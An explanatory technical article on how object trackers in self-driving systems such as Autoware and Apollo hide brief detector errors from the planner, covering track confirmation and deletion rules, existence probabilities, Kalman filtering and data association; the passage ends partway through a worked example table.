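# Object tracking in self-driving cars: how it hides momentary perception errors from the planner, and where it fails

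## Detections, tracks and the object list a planner uses

Object tracking in a self-driving car is software that links sensor readings over time, so that each nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian has one continuing entry in the vehicle's memory. The tracker runs after the detector, which processes one frame at a time, and before the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed. A frame is a single sensor reading, such as a camera image or a sweep of the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Detectors sometimes miss a car or report it as a truck in one frame, then get it right a moment later. A tracker can keep many of these brief mistakes from changing how the car drives, but it has more trouble with lasting mistakes and prolongs some of them.

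### From sensor reading to plan

The developers of Autoware, an open-source driving system, publish its design in enough detail to follow the data from one end to the other. In version 2.0.0, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, cameras, lidar and radar feed a set of detectors. Each detector outputs detections, and each detection reports an object of some class at some place. Up to twelve streams of detections run into a single tracker, which holds the tracks. A track is one object's entry, with its position, speed, class and an identity number, carried from frame to frame. For every batch of detections the tracker goes through the same steps:

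1. It predicts where each tracked object should be at the time of the new data.
2. It decides which detection belongs to which track, a step called association.
3. It corrects each matched track with its detection.
4. It deletes tracks that have grown old or that overlap others.
5. It starts new tracks from detections that matched nothing.

A timer sends the list of tracks onward ten times a second. A prediction module then uses the lanes on a stored map to work out the paths each object may take, and the planner receives the objects with those paths attached. Apollo 2.0, an older open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, also runs perception, prediction and planning in that order. Autoware also has a planner based on a diffusion network, which takes the tracked objects without predicted paths.

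Autoware's present tracker publishes on a timer, predicting its tracks forward to the moment of publication, so a late or missing detector result leaves no gap in what the planner receives. An earlier design merged the outputs of two detectors before tracking and waited for both, so one lost result meant no output for that frame.

Engineers often call the list of tracks the car's world model. *Self-Supervised Velocity Estimation for Automotive Radar Object Detection Networks* (Niederlöhner, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022) uses "stable environment model" in much the same sense. "World model" can also mean a generative neural network that produces the video a camera would record next. Such a network need not contain a list of objects, so it may have no entry to inspect, correct or delete. Some driving systems have no explicit list of tracks either. *DualAD* (2024) describes a move from hand-built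 modules towards learned systems whose parts exchange internal features, and in some of these the features also hold the memory of past frames.

Some of what the planner receives bypasses the tracker. Autoware's *Perception component design* includes a separate output of obstacle points, which are lidar points from anything the car must steer around or stop for, with no identity or speed attached. If the detector misses a car, the car's points may still reach the planner this way. Evaluating a tracker therefore requires knowing the planner's other inputs, because they can compensate for errors the tracker lets through and can also introduce errors it has no opportunity to filter.

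### One car over five frames

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) behind another car travelling at 15. Frames arrive every tenth of a second, so the gap shrinks by half a metre per frame. The tracker has had the car ahead on its list for a few seconds. The detector misses that car in the third frame and labels it a truck in the fourth.

| Frame | True gap | Detector output | Planner's input without tracks | Planner's input with a track |
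|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 m | car, 40.1 m | car, 40.1 m, no speed | car, 40.0 m, 15 m/s |
| 2 | 39.5 m | car, 39.4 m | car, 39.4 m, no speed | car, 39.5 m, 15 m/s |
| 3 | 39.0 m | nothing | empty lane | car, 39.0 m, 15 m/s |
| 4 | 38.5 m | truck, 38.7 m | truck, 38.7 m, no speed | car, 38.6 m, 15 m/s |
| 5 | 38.0 m | car, 37.9 m | car, 37.9 m, no speed | car, 38.0 m, 15 m/s |

In the third frame, no detection lies near the predicted position. The tracker keeps the track on the list and moves it forward by prediction alone, which engineers call coasting. The car ahead should have covered 1.5 m and the self-driving car has covered 2 m, so the gap should be 39.0 m. The tracker predicts in every cycle, but when coasting it skips the correction that normally follows.

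In the fourth frame, the truck detection still updates the car's track because the default settings of Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* let a detection labelled car, truck, bus or trailer match a track of any of those four classes. Pedestrian, bicycle and motorcycle form a second such group. The class the planner receives depends on whether the tracker weighs the new label against the earlier ones or copies it; the table assumes that it weighs them. If the detector had reported a bicycle instead, the settings would have forbidden the match. The wrong label would then have acted as both a miss, leaving the track to coast for a second frame, and a false detection, creating a candidate for a new track.

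Without tracks, the planner's input changes from a car to an empty lane to a truck and back to a car within 0.3 seconds. A single empty frame is unlikely to cause a crash, since the self-driving car travels only 2 m during that frame. More likely, the plan keeps changing, and the self-driving car starts to speed up and then brakes.

### Four kinds of error, and the part of the tracker that acts on each

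A single frame can contain four kinds of error: a miss, a false detection (a report of an object that is not there), a wrong class and a wrong position. The example contains two of them.

When the detector misses an object, the tracker keeps predicting the object's position and deletes the track only after it has gone unmatched for a set number of consecutive frames. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, call that number the reserved age, R. To filter out false detections, the tracker registers an object, creating a track for it, only after detections in a set number of consecutive frames, called the hit count, H. If the detector assigns the wrong class, the track's earlier labels can outvote it. To limit position errors, the tracker uses a gate to reject detections too far from the predicted position and a Kalman filter to blend the remaining detections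 with the prediction.

A box can also be in the right place but point the wrong way. Zeng and Ramezani (2025) found that the headings in lidar detections oscillate from frame to frame. To steady them, they used a Kalman filter with a model of how an object's heading changes. A wrong heading matters to a planner because it can make a parked car look as if it is about to pull out.

Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Tracking* that detection errors need not become tracking errors, because association may reject detections that do not fit. They add that persistent errors can break one object's track into fragments. The planner then receives what looks like several short-lived objects.

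### Why a car needs a tracker even with a good detector

A tracker does more than hide errors. Autoware's developers say its main purpose is to assign identities to objects and estimate their velocities, and both tasks would still be necessary with a flawless detector.

In the first frame of the example, a planner that has only the position of the car ahead cannot tell whether that car is moving or stopped, and the two cases can look identical in one camera image. If the car is stopped 40 m ahead, a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s has to brake hard to stop behind it, at v²/2d = 400/80 = 5 m/s². If the car ahead is moving at 15 m/s, the self-driving car has to slow by only 5 m/s over the same gap, which takes 25/80, or about 0.3 m/s².

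Niederlöhner and colleagues explain that camera and lidar data contain no direct measurement of velocity, and that radar measures only radial speed, which is speed towards or away from the sensor. A car crossing a junction at right angles to the line of sight has a radial speed of almost zero, however fast it is going. There are partial solutions. Several radar reflections from one rigid object, taken at slightly different angles, can reveal its full motion, and Niederlöhner and colleagues trained a network to output a velocity with each detection. Their network can also take in several scans at once, in which case the detector does some of the linking over time that would otherwise be left to the tracker. They still present its output as an aid to tracking.

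Subtracting one position from the next gives a poor estimate of an object's speed. If each position is off by a typical 0.3 m, independently of the other, the difference between them is off by about 0.42 m, which over a tenth of a second makes a speed error of 4.2 m/s. Using positions a full second apart reduces the error to 0.42 m/s, provided the object kept a steady speed and the software has correctly associated both positions with it. The software therefore has to remember earlier positions to estimate speed reliably. Jia and colleagues point out that the planner also relies on each object's past trajectory to predict where the object will go next.

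Once a system has this memory, it can bridge a short miss with almost no extra computation, so error hiding is partly a by-product. Engineers also design for it: the thresholds H and R are there to filter out occasional detector mistakes, and Autoware has an optional component whose only function is to fill in from the tracks when a detector's output briefly stops.

### Origins in radar

Air-defence engineers faced the same problem decades before self-driving cars. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of SAGE, the first air-defence system of the United States, describes a September 1950 demonstration in which radar data travelled over a telephone line to an early real-time computer, which showed an aircraft's position on its monitor. In a 1953 memo, George Valley and Jay Forrester described the system that followed, in which computers would turn reports from a net of radars into tracks, combine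 the tracks into "a complete air situation" and guide weapons from it. A driving system today has a similar outline, but it builds a world model instead of an air situation and controls steering and brakes instead of weapons.

Chong, Coraluppi and Williams (2019), in *Foreword to the Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking*, date the start of the field to Kalman's work on estimation and Sittler's on data association. In *An Optimal Data Association Problem in Surveillance Theory* (1964), Sittler derived the most likely assignment of incoming data to objects, in a form a computer could update as the data arrived, and precisely defined the terms tentative, confirmed and established track. These terms are still used, and Autoware's tracker has a setting, off by default, for publishing "tentative" objects.

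*Multitarget Tracking*, by Vo, Mallick and colleagues, gives a radar example of what a tracker has to sort out. Five aircraft are in range and the radar returns six measurements, three of which are false alarms. One aircraft produces no measurement, and two fly so close together that they produce a single measurement. The measurements are not labeled. Only later scans can separate the aircraft from the false alarms, because a real aircraft keeps appearing where its earlier motion suggests it should be, and random noise seldom does.

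Misses, false detections and position errors have thus been problems since the field began. Wrong classes became prominent with modern detectors, which attach a label such as car or pedestrian to each object. Detections also merge on the road, as when two pedestrians walk side by side and the detector puts one box around both. The tracker then has a miss for one person and a position error for the other.

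### Holding a track steady from a moving car

Unlike a ground radar, a car's sensors move and turn, so even a parked object's position relative to them changes. A tracker could account for steady straight driving by treating it as part of the object's relative speed, but this works less well when the car turns. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, it rotates 2 degrees between frames, and a parked car 50 m ahead appears to jump 1.7 m sideways. By default, Autoware can match a detection labelled car to a car's track only if the two are within 2 m of each other, so the turn alone uses up most of that distance.

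The remedy is to convert every detection into coordinates fixed to the ground. If the self-driving car is at (X₀, Y₀) with heading θ, and an object lies x metres ahead and y metres to the left, the object's position on the map is

X = X₀ + x cos θ − y sin θ

Y = Y₀ + x sin θ + y cos θ

Autoware's tracker keeps its tracks in the map's frame of reference by default, so a parked car's coordinates stay the same as the self-driving car moves. An earlier Autoware design starts each cycle by converting the existing tracks to the most recent coordinate frame. Both approaches depend on an accurate estimate of the self-driving car's own movement.

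Engineers also call this kind of alignment "registration", which is the second ambiguous word. In tracking, registration is the step at which the tracker adds an object to the list after repeated detections. In work on lidar and sensor calibration, it means bringing scans or sensors into one coordinate frame, which has to work before the tracker can add objects to its list. Zhang et al. note in *SDP-Net* that aligning successive lidar scans requires either the car's location or an algorithm such as ICP (iterative closest point), which shifts one scan until it fits the other. ICP assumes that nothing in the scene moves, which is not true in traffic. Even perfect alignment lines up only the stationary parts of a scene. A moving car appears at a different place in each aligned scan, which is why Niederlöhner and colleagues also give their network the age of every radar point.

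Small alignment errors matter most at long range. If the estimated heading shifts by a tenth of a degree between two frames, an object 50 m away appears to move 9 cm sideways, which over a tenth of a second is a false speed of almost 0.9 m/s. This happens even when the detections are correct, and it affects every object at that distance at once. Autoware's tracker can account for uncertainty in the car's own motion, but this option is off in the documented default settings.

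## Deciding when to add an object and when to delete it

The rules for adding and deleting tracks determine how many brief errors the tracker hides, how late a real object appears on the list, and how long a vanished one stays there.

### The stages of a track

Most trackers take a track through the same stages, though the names vary. A detection that matches nothing on the list starts a tentative track, which the tracker updates but normally keeps from the planner. If enough further detections match, the tracker confirms the track and starts sending it to the planner. The hit count H controls this step, so in a tracker with tentative tracks, registering an object means confirming its track. A confirmed track coasts when no detection matches it. It returns to normal if a detection matches it again, but if it goes unmatched for long enough, the tracker deletes it.

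A highway tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) uses typical rules for adding and deleting objects. It confirms a track once it is at least half a second old and has at least five matched detections. It deletes a confirmed track after half a second without a match, and a tentative one after 0.2 seconds. The shorter limit makes sense because a tentative track has little evidence to support it, so a missed detection is more likely to mean that nothing was ever there.

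The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends increasing a coasting track's stated uncertainty and lowering its survival score at every miss. The tracker in *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) also stores each coasting object's projected path, because the predicted position can drift away from where the object reappears.

### Counting hits and misses

The simplest rule adds an object after H consecutive hits and deletes it after R consecutive misses. It needs only two whole numbers, and its behaviour is easy to state and test. An object that the detector never misses joins the list in its Hth frame, and an object that disappears leaves R frames later, unless a false detection matches its track.

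The weakness is that the counters reset. If a new track needs H = 4 detections in a row, and the detector finds a real car in three frames but misses it in the next, the count starts again from zero. Once the object has a track, resetting helps to keep it, because a single detection clears all the misses so far. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested printed patches that hide a stop sign from a detector. The most effective patch hid the sign in 71% of frames overall, but in simulation the car never drove past the stop line. At close range, the detector still found the sign often enough to prevent the R misses in a row needed to delete its track. False detections can likewise prevent the deletion of a track for an object that isn't there.

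An M-of-N rule confirms a track once M of the last N frames contain a matching detection, consecutive or not. Three out of five is a common choice. If the detector finds an object in half of all frames, at random, three hits in a row take 14 frames on average, while three out of five take about 7. At a 90% detection rate, the averages are 3.7 and 3.3 frames. However, three out of five also confirms more false detections. If a false detection has a 10% chance of recurring at the same place in each later frame, it has a 1% chance of producing three hits in a row in the first three frames, but a 5% chance of reaching three out of five.

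*ModTrack* (2026) has a compromise in which a miss lowers the hit counter by one instead of resetting it. At a 50% detection rate, such a counter takes 20 frames on average to reach four, compared with 30 for one that resets. (ModTrack also limits the misses a tentative track may have, which this figure leaves out.)

Trackers can also use windowed counts to decide when to delete a track. The tracker in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) requires more detections in its window to confirm a track than to keep one. The gap between the two thresholds stops a track with a borderline count from repeatedly appearing on and disappearing from the planner's list.

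Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues compared rules of this kind in a driving simulator where some vehicles shared their detections (*Analyzing Track Management Strategies for Multi Object Tracking in Cooperative Autonomous Driving*). They scored each rule by average precision, which is higher when the tracker lists most of the real objects and few false ones. On a highway with light traffic and a quarter of the vehicles sharing, a rule requiring two consecutive detections scored at most 9%, one requiring two detections in total scored about 16%, and one based on a running confidence score reached almost 25%. The researchers concluded that counting consecutive detections is unsuitable for autonomous driving.

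That conclusion is probably too broad. The simulated vehicles had only cameras, many objects were hidden from view, and every rule scored poorly. The test is good evidence against resetting the count for objects that the detector sees intermittently. It has less bearing on a car in plain view 30 m ahead, which a modern detector finds in nearly every frame.

### Settings in published systems

Wang and colleagues list (H, R) pairs of (4, 6) for Baidu's Apollo, as of 2022, and (3, 5) for Autoware.AI, an older generation of Autoware. They also list a research setting of (4, 40), which they attribute to *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2019). But Zhu and colleagues set the thresholds in proportion to the frame rate, with 0.2 seconds' worth of frames to start a track and 2 seconds' worth to end it. That gives (4, 40) at 20 frames a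 second and (6, 60) at 30.

| Setting | To register | To delete | In seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, from Wang and colleagues | 4 hits in a row | 6 misses in a row | 0.4 and 0.6 at 10 frames a second |
| Autoware.AI, from Wang and colleagues | 3 hits in a row | 5 misses in a row | 0.3 and 0.5 at 10 frames a second |
| Zhu and colleagues at 20 frames a second | 4 hits in a row | 40 misses in a row | 0.2 and 2 |
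| Zhu and colleagues at 30 frames a second | 6 hits in a row | 60 misses in a row | 0.2 and 2 |
| *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* | 5 hits and an age of 0.5 s | 0.5 s without a match | at least 0.5, and 0.5 |
| Autoware, earlier version | 3 measurements | 1 s lifetime | varies, and 1 |
| Autoware, recent version | no count listed | 1 s lifetime | varies, and 1 |

The 0.2 and 2 second rule is a weak guide for a car. Chu, Ouyang and colleagues (2017) had already used the same values in a tracker built on a neural network. Zhu and colleagues chose theirs by the score they produced on the training videos of MOT16, a tracking benchmark. That score, called MOTA, is

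MOTA = 1 − (false positives + misses + identity switches) / number of true objects

with each sum running over all frames. A missed pedestrian 5 m in front of the car therefore counts the same as one 80 m away. Zhu and colleagues' tracker also uses the 2 seconds to recognise a lost person again by appearance, which is a different job from telling a planner where an unseen car is. Jia and colleagues note that real deployments use smaller values of both H and R.

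Autoware has moved away from fixed counts. Its earlier documentation gives the number of measurements after which the tracker treats a track as "confident", but the more recent version no longer lists that setting. The earlier number is not exactly equivalent to H, because several detectors can feed the tracker, so three measurements may arrive in less than three frames of any one sensor.

Small differences between settings may affect how the car drives. Wang and colleagues simulated a car approaching a patched stop sign at 35 mph and braking at a gentle 3.4 m/s². The car ran the sign in 20% of simulations with Apollo's pair and 50% with Autoware.AI's. When it could brake at 6 m/s², it never ran the sign with either pair. Wang and colleagues generally ran ten simulations per setting, so the difference between 20% and 50% could be due to chance.

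### Waiting times if errors are independent

How long the tracker takes to add an object and how long it keeps it both depend on the detector's error rate. These times are simple to calculate if each frame's error is independent of the last.

Let p be the chance of a miss in any one frame, and let E(R) be the average number of frames until R misses in a row. The detector must first produce R − 1 misses in a row, which takes E(R − 1) frames on average, and then comes one more frame. If that frame is also a miss, the run is complete. If it is a hit, which has probability 1 − p, the wait starts over. So

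E(R) = E(R − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) E(R)

which rearranges to E(R) = (E(R − 1) + 1)/p. Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(R) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᴿ = (1 − pᴿ) / (pᴿ(1 − p))

The same formula gives the wait for registration, with H in place of R and the detection rate in place of p. The table uses Apollo's pair, 10 frames a second, and a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s).

| Detection rate | Average wait to register (H = 4) | Distance travelled meanwhile | Average wait to lose the track (R = 6) |
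|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.2 frames | 8 m | 1.1 million frames (31 hours) |
| 80% | 7.2 frames | 11 m | 19,530 frames (33 minutes) |
| 70% | 10.5 frames | 16.5 m | 1,958 frames (3.3 minutes) |
| 50% | 30 frames | 47 m | 126 frames (13 seconds) |

As the detector gets worse, the tracker takes longer to register new objects, but the rate at which it loses existing tracks rises far more. When the detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, registration takes about six times as long, but tracks disappear almost 9,000 times as often. A tracker can therefore look excellent in tests on clear days and fail often in heavy rain with the same settings.

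The figures are for one object. A car tracking 20 objects, each detected 90% of the time, would lose one of them about every hour and a half.

The formula gives unrealistic results for large R. With R at 40 and a detector that misses half the time, the average wait is 2.2 trillion frames, or more than 3,000 years at 20 frames a second. No real detector behaves like this, because whatever causes one miss often causes the next.

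### The price of a larger H or R

Raising H sharply reduces the number of false objects that reach the planner. If the detector produces one false detection per frame at 10 frames a second, the planner receives 36,000 false objects an hour with H at 1. If each false detection has a 10% chance of recurring at the same place in the next frame, every extra required hit cuts that number by a factor of ten, to 36 an hour at H = 4 and about one every three hours at H = 6. A false detection that recurs in every frame, such as one caused by a picture of a person on the back of a bus, reaches the planner however high H is.

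This filtering also delays reports of real objects. With H = 4 at 10 frames a second, even if detection is perfect, the tracker reports a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van to the planner only in the fourth frame, 0.3 seconds after the first detection. At 35 mph, the car travels almost 5 m in that time. If the detector has a 50% chance of finding the object in each frame, raising H from 4 to 6 increases the average wait from 30 frames to 126.

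A larger R bridges longer gaps in detection but also keeps objects for longer after they have gone. Suppose the car ahead slows down and turns into a driveway. The detector correctly stops reporting a car in the lane, but if the tracker has not yet picked up the turn, the track may continue straight ahead as a slow car directly in front. With R = 6, this ghost lasts 0.6 seconds. With a 2-second limit, a self-driving car at 35 mph travels 31 m before the ghost is deleted, and the planner may brake for it. Jia and colleagues warn that a track moved into the self-driving car's lane for 2 seconds could cause an emergency stop and possibly a rear-end crash.

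H and R also interact. At 36 false registrations an hour, an R of 0.6 seconds keeps false objects on the list for at least 22 seconds of every hour, and an R of 2 seconds keeps them there for at least 72. An engineer who raises R to bridge misses may therefore have to raise H as well, which further delays adding real objects to the list.

A long coast is also of limited use. If a track assumes constant speed and the unseen car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the car's true position falls behind the predicted one by ½ × 6 × t², which is 1.1 m after 0.6 seconds and 12 m after 2 seconds. By then the planner still has the car on its list, but with a gap that is 12 m too long.

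### Estimating the probability that an object exists

Counting rules give all hits equal weight and all misses equal weight. A tracker can instead keep a probability that the object exists and update it every frame with Bayes' rule, which revises a probability given new evidence. The update requires the probability that the detector reports a detection at the track's position if the object is there, P(D), and if it is not, P(F).

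Suppose P(D) is 0.9, P(F) is 0.2, and the tracker currently gives the object a probability of 0.5. Out of 1,000 such tracks, 500 belong to real objects and produce 450 detections, while the 500 that belong to nothing produce 100. When a detection arrives, the chance that the object is real is therefore 450/550, or 0.82. For any starting probability p, the new value is

after a hit: P(D) p / [P(D) p + P(F)(1 − p)]

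after a miss: (1 − P(D)) p / [(1 − P(D)) p + (1 − P(F))(1 − p)]

A second hit raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.95. A miss then lowers it to 0.72, and another hit raises it to 0.92. A rule that required three consecutive hits would have reset its count to zero at the miss.

With these numbers, each hit multiplies the odds that the object exists by 4.5 and each miss divides them by 8. Blickfeld, a lidar manufacturer, documents a tracker that by default deletes an object when its existence probability falls to 0.01. With that threshold, the tracker would delete a track that starts at even odds and gets two hits at the fourth miss in a row. After ten hits, deletion would take ten misses. It is reasonable to keep a well-established track somewhat longer, but a long history is poor evidence that a car is still on the road. Capping the probability at 0.99 would limit the number of misses before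 deletion to five.

Autoware also keeps an existence probability for each track. It updates this probability when a detection matches the track, using assumed rates of true and false detections, and lets it decay over time when nothing matches. In August 2025 a developer lengthened the half-life of this decay from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to reduce the loss of tracks, according to a copy of the code change published by the code-analysis company CodeScene (2026). After one second without a match, a track now keeps 25% of its starting probability instead of 10%. MathWorks' *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker* can also use existence probability instead of counts to confirm and delete tracks.

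A simpler version uses the confidence score that the detector attaches to each detection. Benbarka, Schröder and Zell (2021), in *Score refinement for confidence-based 3D multi-object tracking*, ask why a tracker should wait for more matches when the first detection already has a score of 0.95. In their method a track's score falls by a fixed amount every frame and rises with each match. One of their update formulas is

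new score = 1 − (1 − track score)(1 − detection score)

If a track's score has fallen to 0.5 and a detection with a score of 0.8 matches it, the new score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Without a match, the score would stay at 0.5 and fall again in the next frame.

Benbarka and colleagues compared this with counting on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. For a tracker with a Kalman filter, MOTA rose from 55.3% to 58.3%, with about 1,000 fewer misses and slightly fewer false positives. With a simpler filter, misses fell from 21,546 to 18,882, but false positives rose from 12,295 to 13,666. That trade may not help a planner, because its effect depends on where the extra false objects are. They also found that requiring more hits always lowered the score. But the annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so an extra hit there adds five times as much delay as it would at 10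 frames a second.

All these methods depend on estimates that may be wrong. If an engineer sets P(F) too low, two false detections can make a nonexistent object seem almost certain to be real. Detector scores can also mislead. *RobMOT* reports that score thresholds fail for distant and partly hidden objects, because real objects score lower in those conditions and some false ones score above the threshold. H and R don't require such estimates, so they are worth keeping as outer limits on a rule that uses a probability.

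### Using weak detections to keep a track alive

Detectors usually discard detections below a certain score, but some of those are real objects seen poorly. ByteTrack, a widely used tracking method, first matches high-scoring detections to tracks, then tries to match the remaining tracks to low-scoring detections. It discards the low-scoring detections that match no track, so a weak detection can continue a track but never start one. *Multi-Object Tracking*, from WATonomous, a student self-driving team at the University of Waterloo, uses a modified ByteTrack for three-dimensional boxes of objects around the car.

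The asymmetry follows from Bayes' rule. A low-confidence detection of a pedestrian is probably false in an arbitrary place but probably true where a pedestrian was walking a tenth of a second earlier.

Weak detections can make a track last much longer. Suppose strong detections cover 80% of frames and weak ones cover half of the rest. The rate of misses that count toward deletion then drops from 20% to 10%. With R = 6, the average time to lose the track rises from 33 minutes to 31 hours, if the misses are independent. But background clutter can also produce weak detections, and if these fall near a coasting track, the tracker may keep a ghost that it would otherwise have deleted.

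### Settings that vary with the situation

A miss is weak evidence that an object is gone if the object is behind a bus. *OptiPMB* (2025) counts the lidar points inside each track's predicted box to estimate whether something blocks the view, and adjusts the detection probability accordingly. In the example above, if P(D) is lowered from 0.9 to 0.3 for a hidden object, a miss reduces the existence probability from 0.95 to 0.947 instead of 0.72. MathWorks' *Track-Oriented Multi-Hypothesis Tracker* has a cruder option, in which misses do not count towards deletion if the sensors could not have detected the object.

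When few lidar points fall inside a tracked object's box, the object may be hidden or it may have left. The paths of the lidar beams can often show which. If the beams stop at a surface in front of the box, the object may still be there. If they pass through the box and hit the road or a wall behind it, the space is free and the tracker should delete the track sooner. Without this check, a tracker that keeps tracks longer to allow for occlusion could also keep tracks of objects that aren't there.

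Distance matters because detection rates fall with it. For an unaltered stop sign, Wang and colleagues measured how often an old detector, YOLO v2, found it at each range:

- under 10 m: 100% of frames
- 10 to 15 m: 71%
- 15 to 20 m: 31%
- beyond 20 m: none

If each rate held indefinitely, registering an object with H = 4 would take an average of 4 frames in the nearest range, 10 in the second and 150 in the third. A lower H at long range would register objects earlier, but RobMOT's finding about scores suggests that distant false detections are also harder to filter out. An M-of-N rule works better here because it tolerates missed detections without accepting an object on only one or two detections.

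Settings can also differ by class. Autoware's earlier version had a separate confirmation count for each of eight classes, though all eight defaulted to three. Separate deletion limits would also make sense, because a truck's position one second ahead is fairly predictable, while a pedestrian can stop or turn within a step. If a pedestrian stops just as their track starts coasting at 1.5 m/s, the track will be 3 m away from them after 2 seconds, which is almost the width of a lane.

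The consequences of each mistake should affect the thresholds too. If ignoring a real object costs C(miss) and reacting to a false one costs C(false), reacting is the better choice when the existence probability exceeds

C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss))

If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake once the probability that a pedestrian is there reaches 1%. The ratio depends on the manoeuvre. Easing off the accelerator for a false object does almost no harm, while an emergency stop in dense traffic can injure people, so a single confirmation threshold cannot suit both. If the tracker passed tentative objects to the planner with their probabilities, the planner could slow the car gently at the first sign of a pedestrian and brake hard only as the evidence built up.

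## Filtering wrong positions and speeds

A correctly registered object can still have the wrong position or speed on the planner's list. Most trackers limit these errors with a Kalman filter, which stores an estimate of each object's position and speed and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method dates from 1960. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026), a neural network that reconstructs driving scenes from camera video, still uses a constant-speed Kalman filter to turn its detections into tracks.

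### One cycle of the filter

Each frame takes the tracker through one cycle of prediction, association, gating and update. Andersson and Lundberg (2026), in *Evaluating Motion Model Hypotheses for Automotive Radar Tracking*, set out the standard equations. The prediction is

x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The tracker then compares the prediction with a detection:

y = z − C x⁻

S = C P⁻ Cᵀ + V

The gate uses a squared distance, and rejects the match if it exceeds a threshold:

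d² = yᵀ S⁻¹ y

If the match passes, the update is

K = P⁻ Cᵀ S⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K y

P = (I − K C) P⁻

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, x⁻ | the object's estimated state (here position and speed), and its prediction for the new frame |
| P, P⁻ | the uncertainty of x and of x⁻, as covariance matrices |
| F | the motion model; at constant speed, new position = old position + speed × time between frames |
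| Q | process noise: the uncertainty added in each frame because the object may speed up, brake or turn |
| z | the position in the detection |
| C | a matrix that picks out the part of the state the detector measures |
| y | the residual: how far the detection lies from the prediction |
| V | measurement noise: the variance of the detector's position errors |
| S | the expected variance of the residual |
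| K | the gain: how strongly the residual changes each part of the state |
| I | the identity matrix; ᵀ transposes a matrix and ⁻¹ inverts it |

Most textbooks write H and R for C and V. Those letters have nothing to do with the hit count and the reserved age.

Suppose a car's predicted sideways position has a variance of 0.10 m², and the detector's errors have a variance of 0.15 m² (a typical error of 0.39 m). Then S is 0.25 m², so residuals should be around 0.5 m. The position gain is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, so the track moves 40% of the way from the prediction to the detection.

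The filter also corrects the speed, even if the detector measures only position. If a car keeps appearing to the left of its predicted position, its estimated leftward speed is probably too low. The filter can make this correction because the matrix P contains the correlation between position and speed errors. In *Foundation4D*, the detector also outputs a speed for each object, which the filter treats as a second measurement.

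A turning car's motion does not fit these linear equations. The extended Kalman filter, which Autoware uses, handles turns by approximating the motion as linear around the current estimate.

### Matching detections to tracks

The tracker scores each possible pairing of a detection with a track. One common score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detected and predicted boxes divided by the total area they cover. For a car 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, a sideways shift of 1.2 m reduces the IoU from 1 to 0.2, and a shift of 2 m reduces it to zero. A 2 m shift along the car's length reduces it only to 0.38. IoU therefore falls faster with sideways errors than with lengthwise ones. It also falls quickly for small objects, and a pedestrian's box may lose all overlap after half a metre.

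The other common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², which measures the residual relative to its expected size. A residual of 1 m gives a d² of 4 if the expected deviation is 0.5 m, and 0.25 if it is 2 m. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes a broader score that combines differences in location, direction, box size, number of lidar points and the distribution of those points.

Most trackers then choose the one-to-one matching with the best total score. Suppose the tracker predicts two pedestrians on a pavement at 0 m and 1.1 m, and the detector reports people at 0.5 m and −1.2 m. Taking the closest pair first would match the detection at 0.5 m to the first pedestrian and leave the second with a detection 2.3 m away, for a total distance of 2.8 m. Swapping the two detections gives distances of 1.2 m and 0.6 m, a total of 1.8 m. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching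 without trying every combination. Apollo, *Foundation4D* and the camera trackers that Wu and colleagues tested all use it, while Autoware uses a faster solver for the same kind of problem.

In Autoware, a car detection must by default pass the statistical distance gate, lie within 2 m of a car's track, have a footprint of 3.6 to 12.1 m², and overlap the predicted box at least slightly to match that track. For a truck detection and a truck's track, the distance limit is 5 m and the minimum IoU is 0.1.

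Choosing a single detection is risky if two are almost equally likely. Joint probabilistic data association corrects the track with a weighted sum of the residuals instead:

y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

Each weight is the probability that the detection belongs to the track, and the remainder is the probability that none of them does. If one detection lies 0.3 m to the left of the predicted position with a weight of 80%, and another lies 1 m to the right with a weight of 15%, the combined residual is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09 m to the left. The method avoids committing to a wrong match, but it works poorly when objects are close together. If two pedestrians walk side by side and each detection has a 50% chance of belonging to either of them, both tracks move towards the midpoint between them.

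### What one bad detection does

If detections arrive regularly and the noise settings stay the same, the gains of a constant-speed filter settle to fixed values. Gains of 0.4 for position and 0.1 for speed suit the car in the example above. At 10 frames a second, with T = 0.1 s between frames, the update becomes

new position = predicted position + 0.4 y

new speed = predicted speed + 0.1 y / T

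Suppose the car is driving straight ahead in the next lane, and the detector places it 2 m too far to one side in a single frame. Without a gate, the track moves 0.8 m sideways and gains a false sideways speed of 0.1 × 2/0.1 = 2 m/s. The next prediction adds another 0.2 m, which puts the track 1 m from the real car. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m of space on each side, so the planner may receive a track that crosses the lane line.

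If every later detection is correct, the track recovers like this:

| Frame | Detection | Track's position error | Track's false sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m off | 0.80 m | 2.00 m/s |
| 2 | correct | 0.60 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 3 | correct | 0.42 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 4 | correct | 0.27 m | −0.15 m/s |
| 5 | correct | 0.15 m | −0.41 m/s |
| 6 | correct | 0.07 m | −0.52 m/s |
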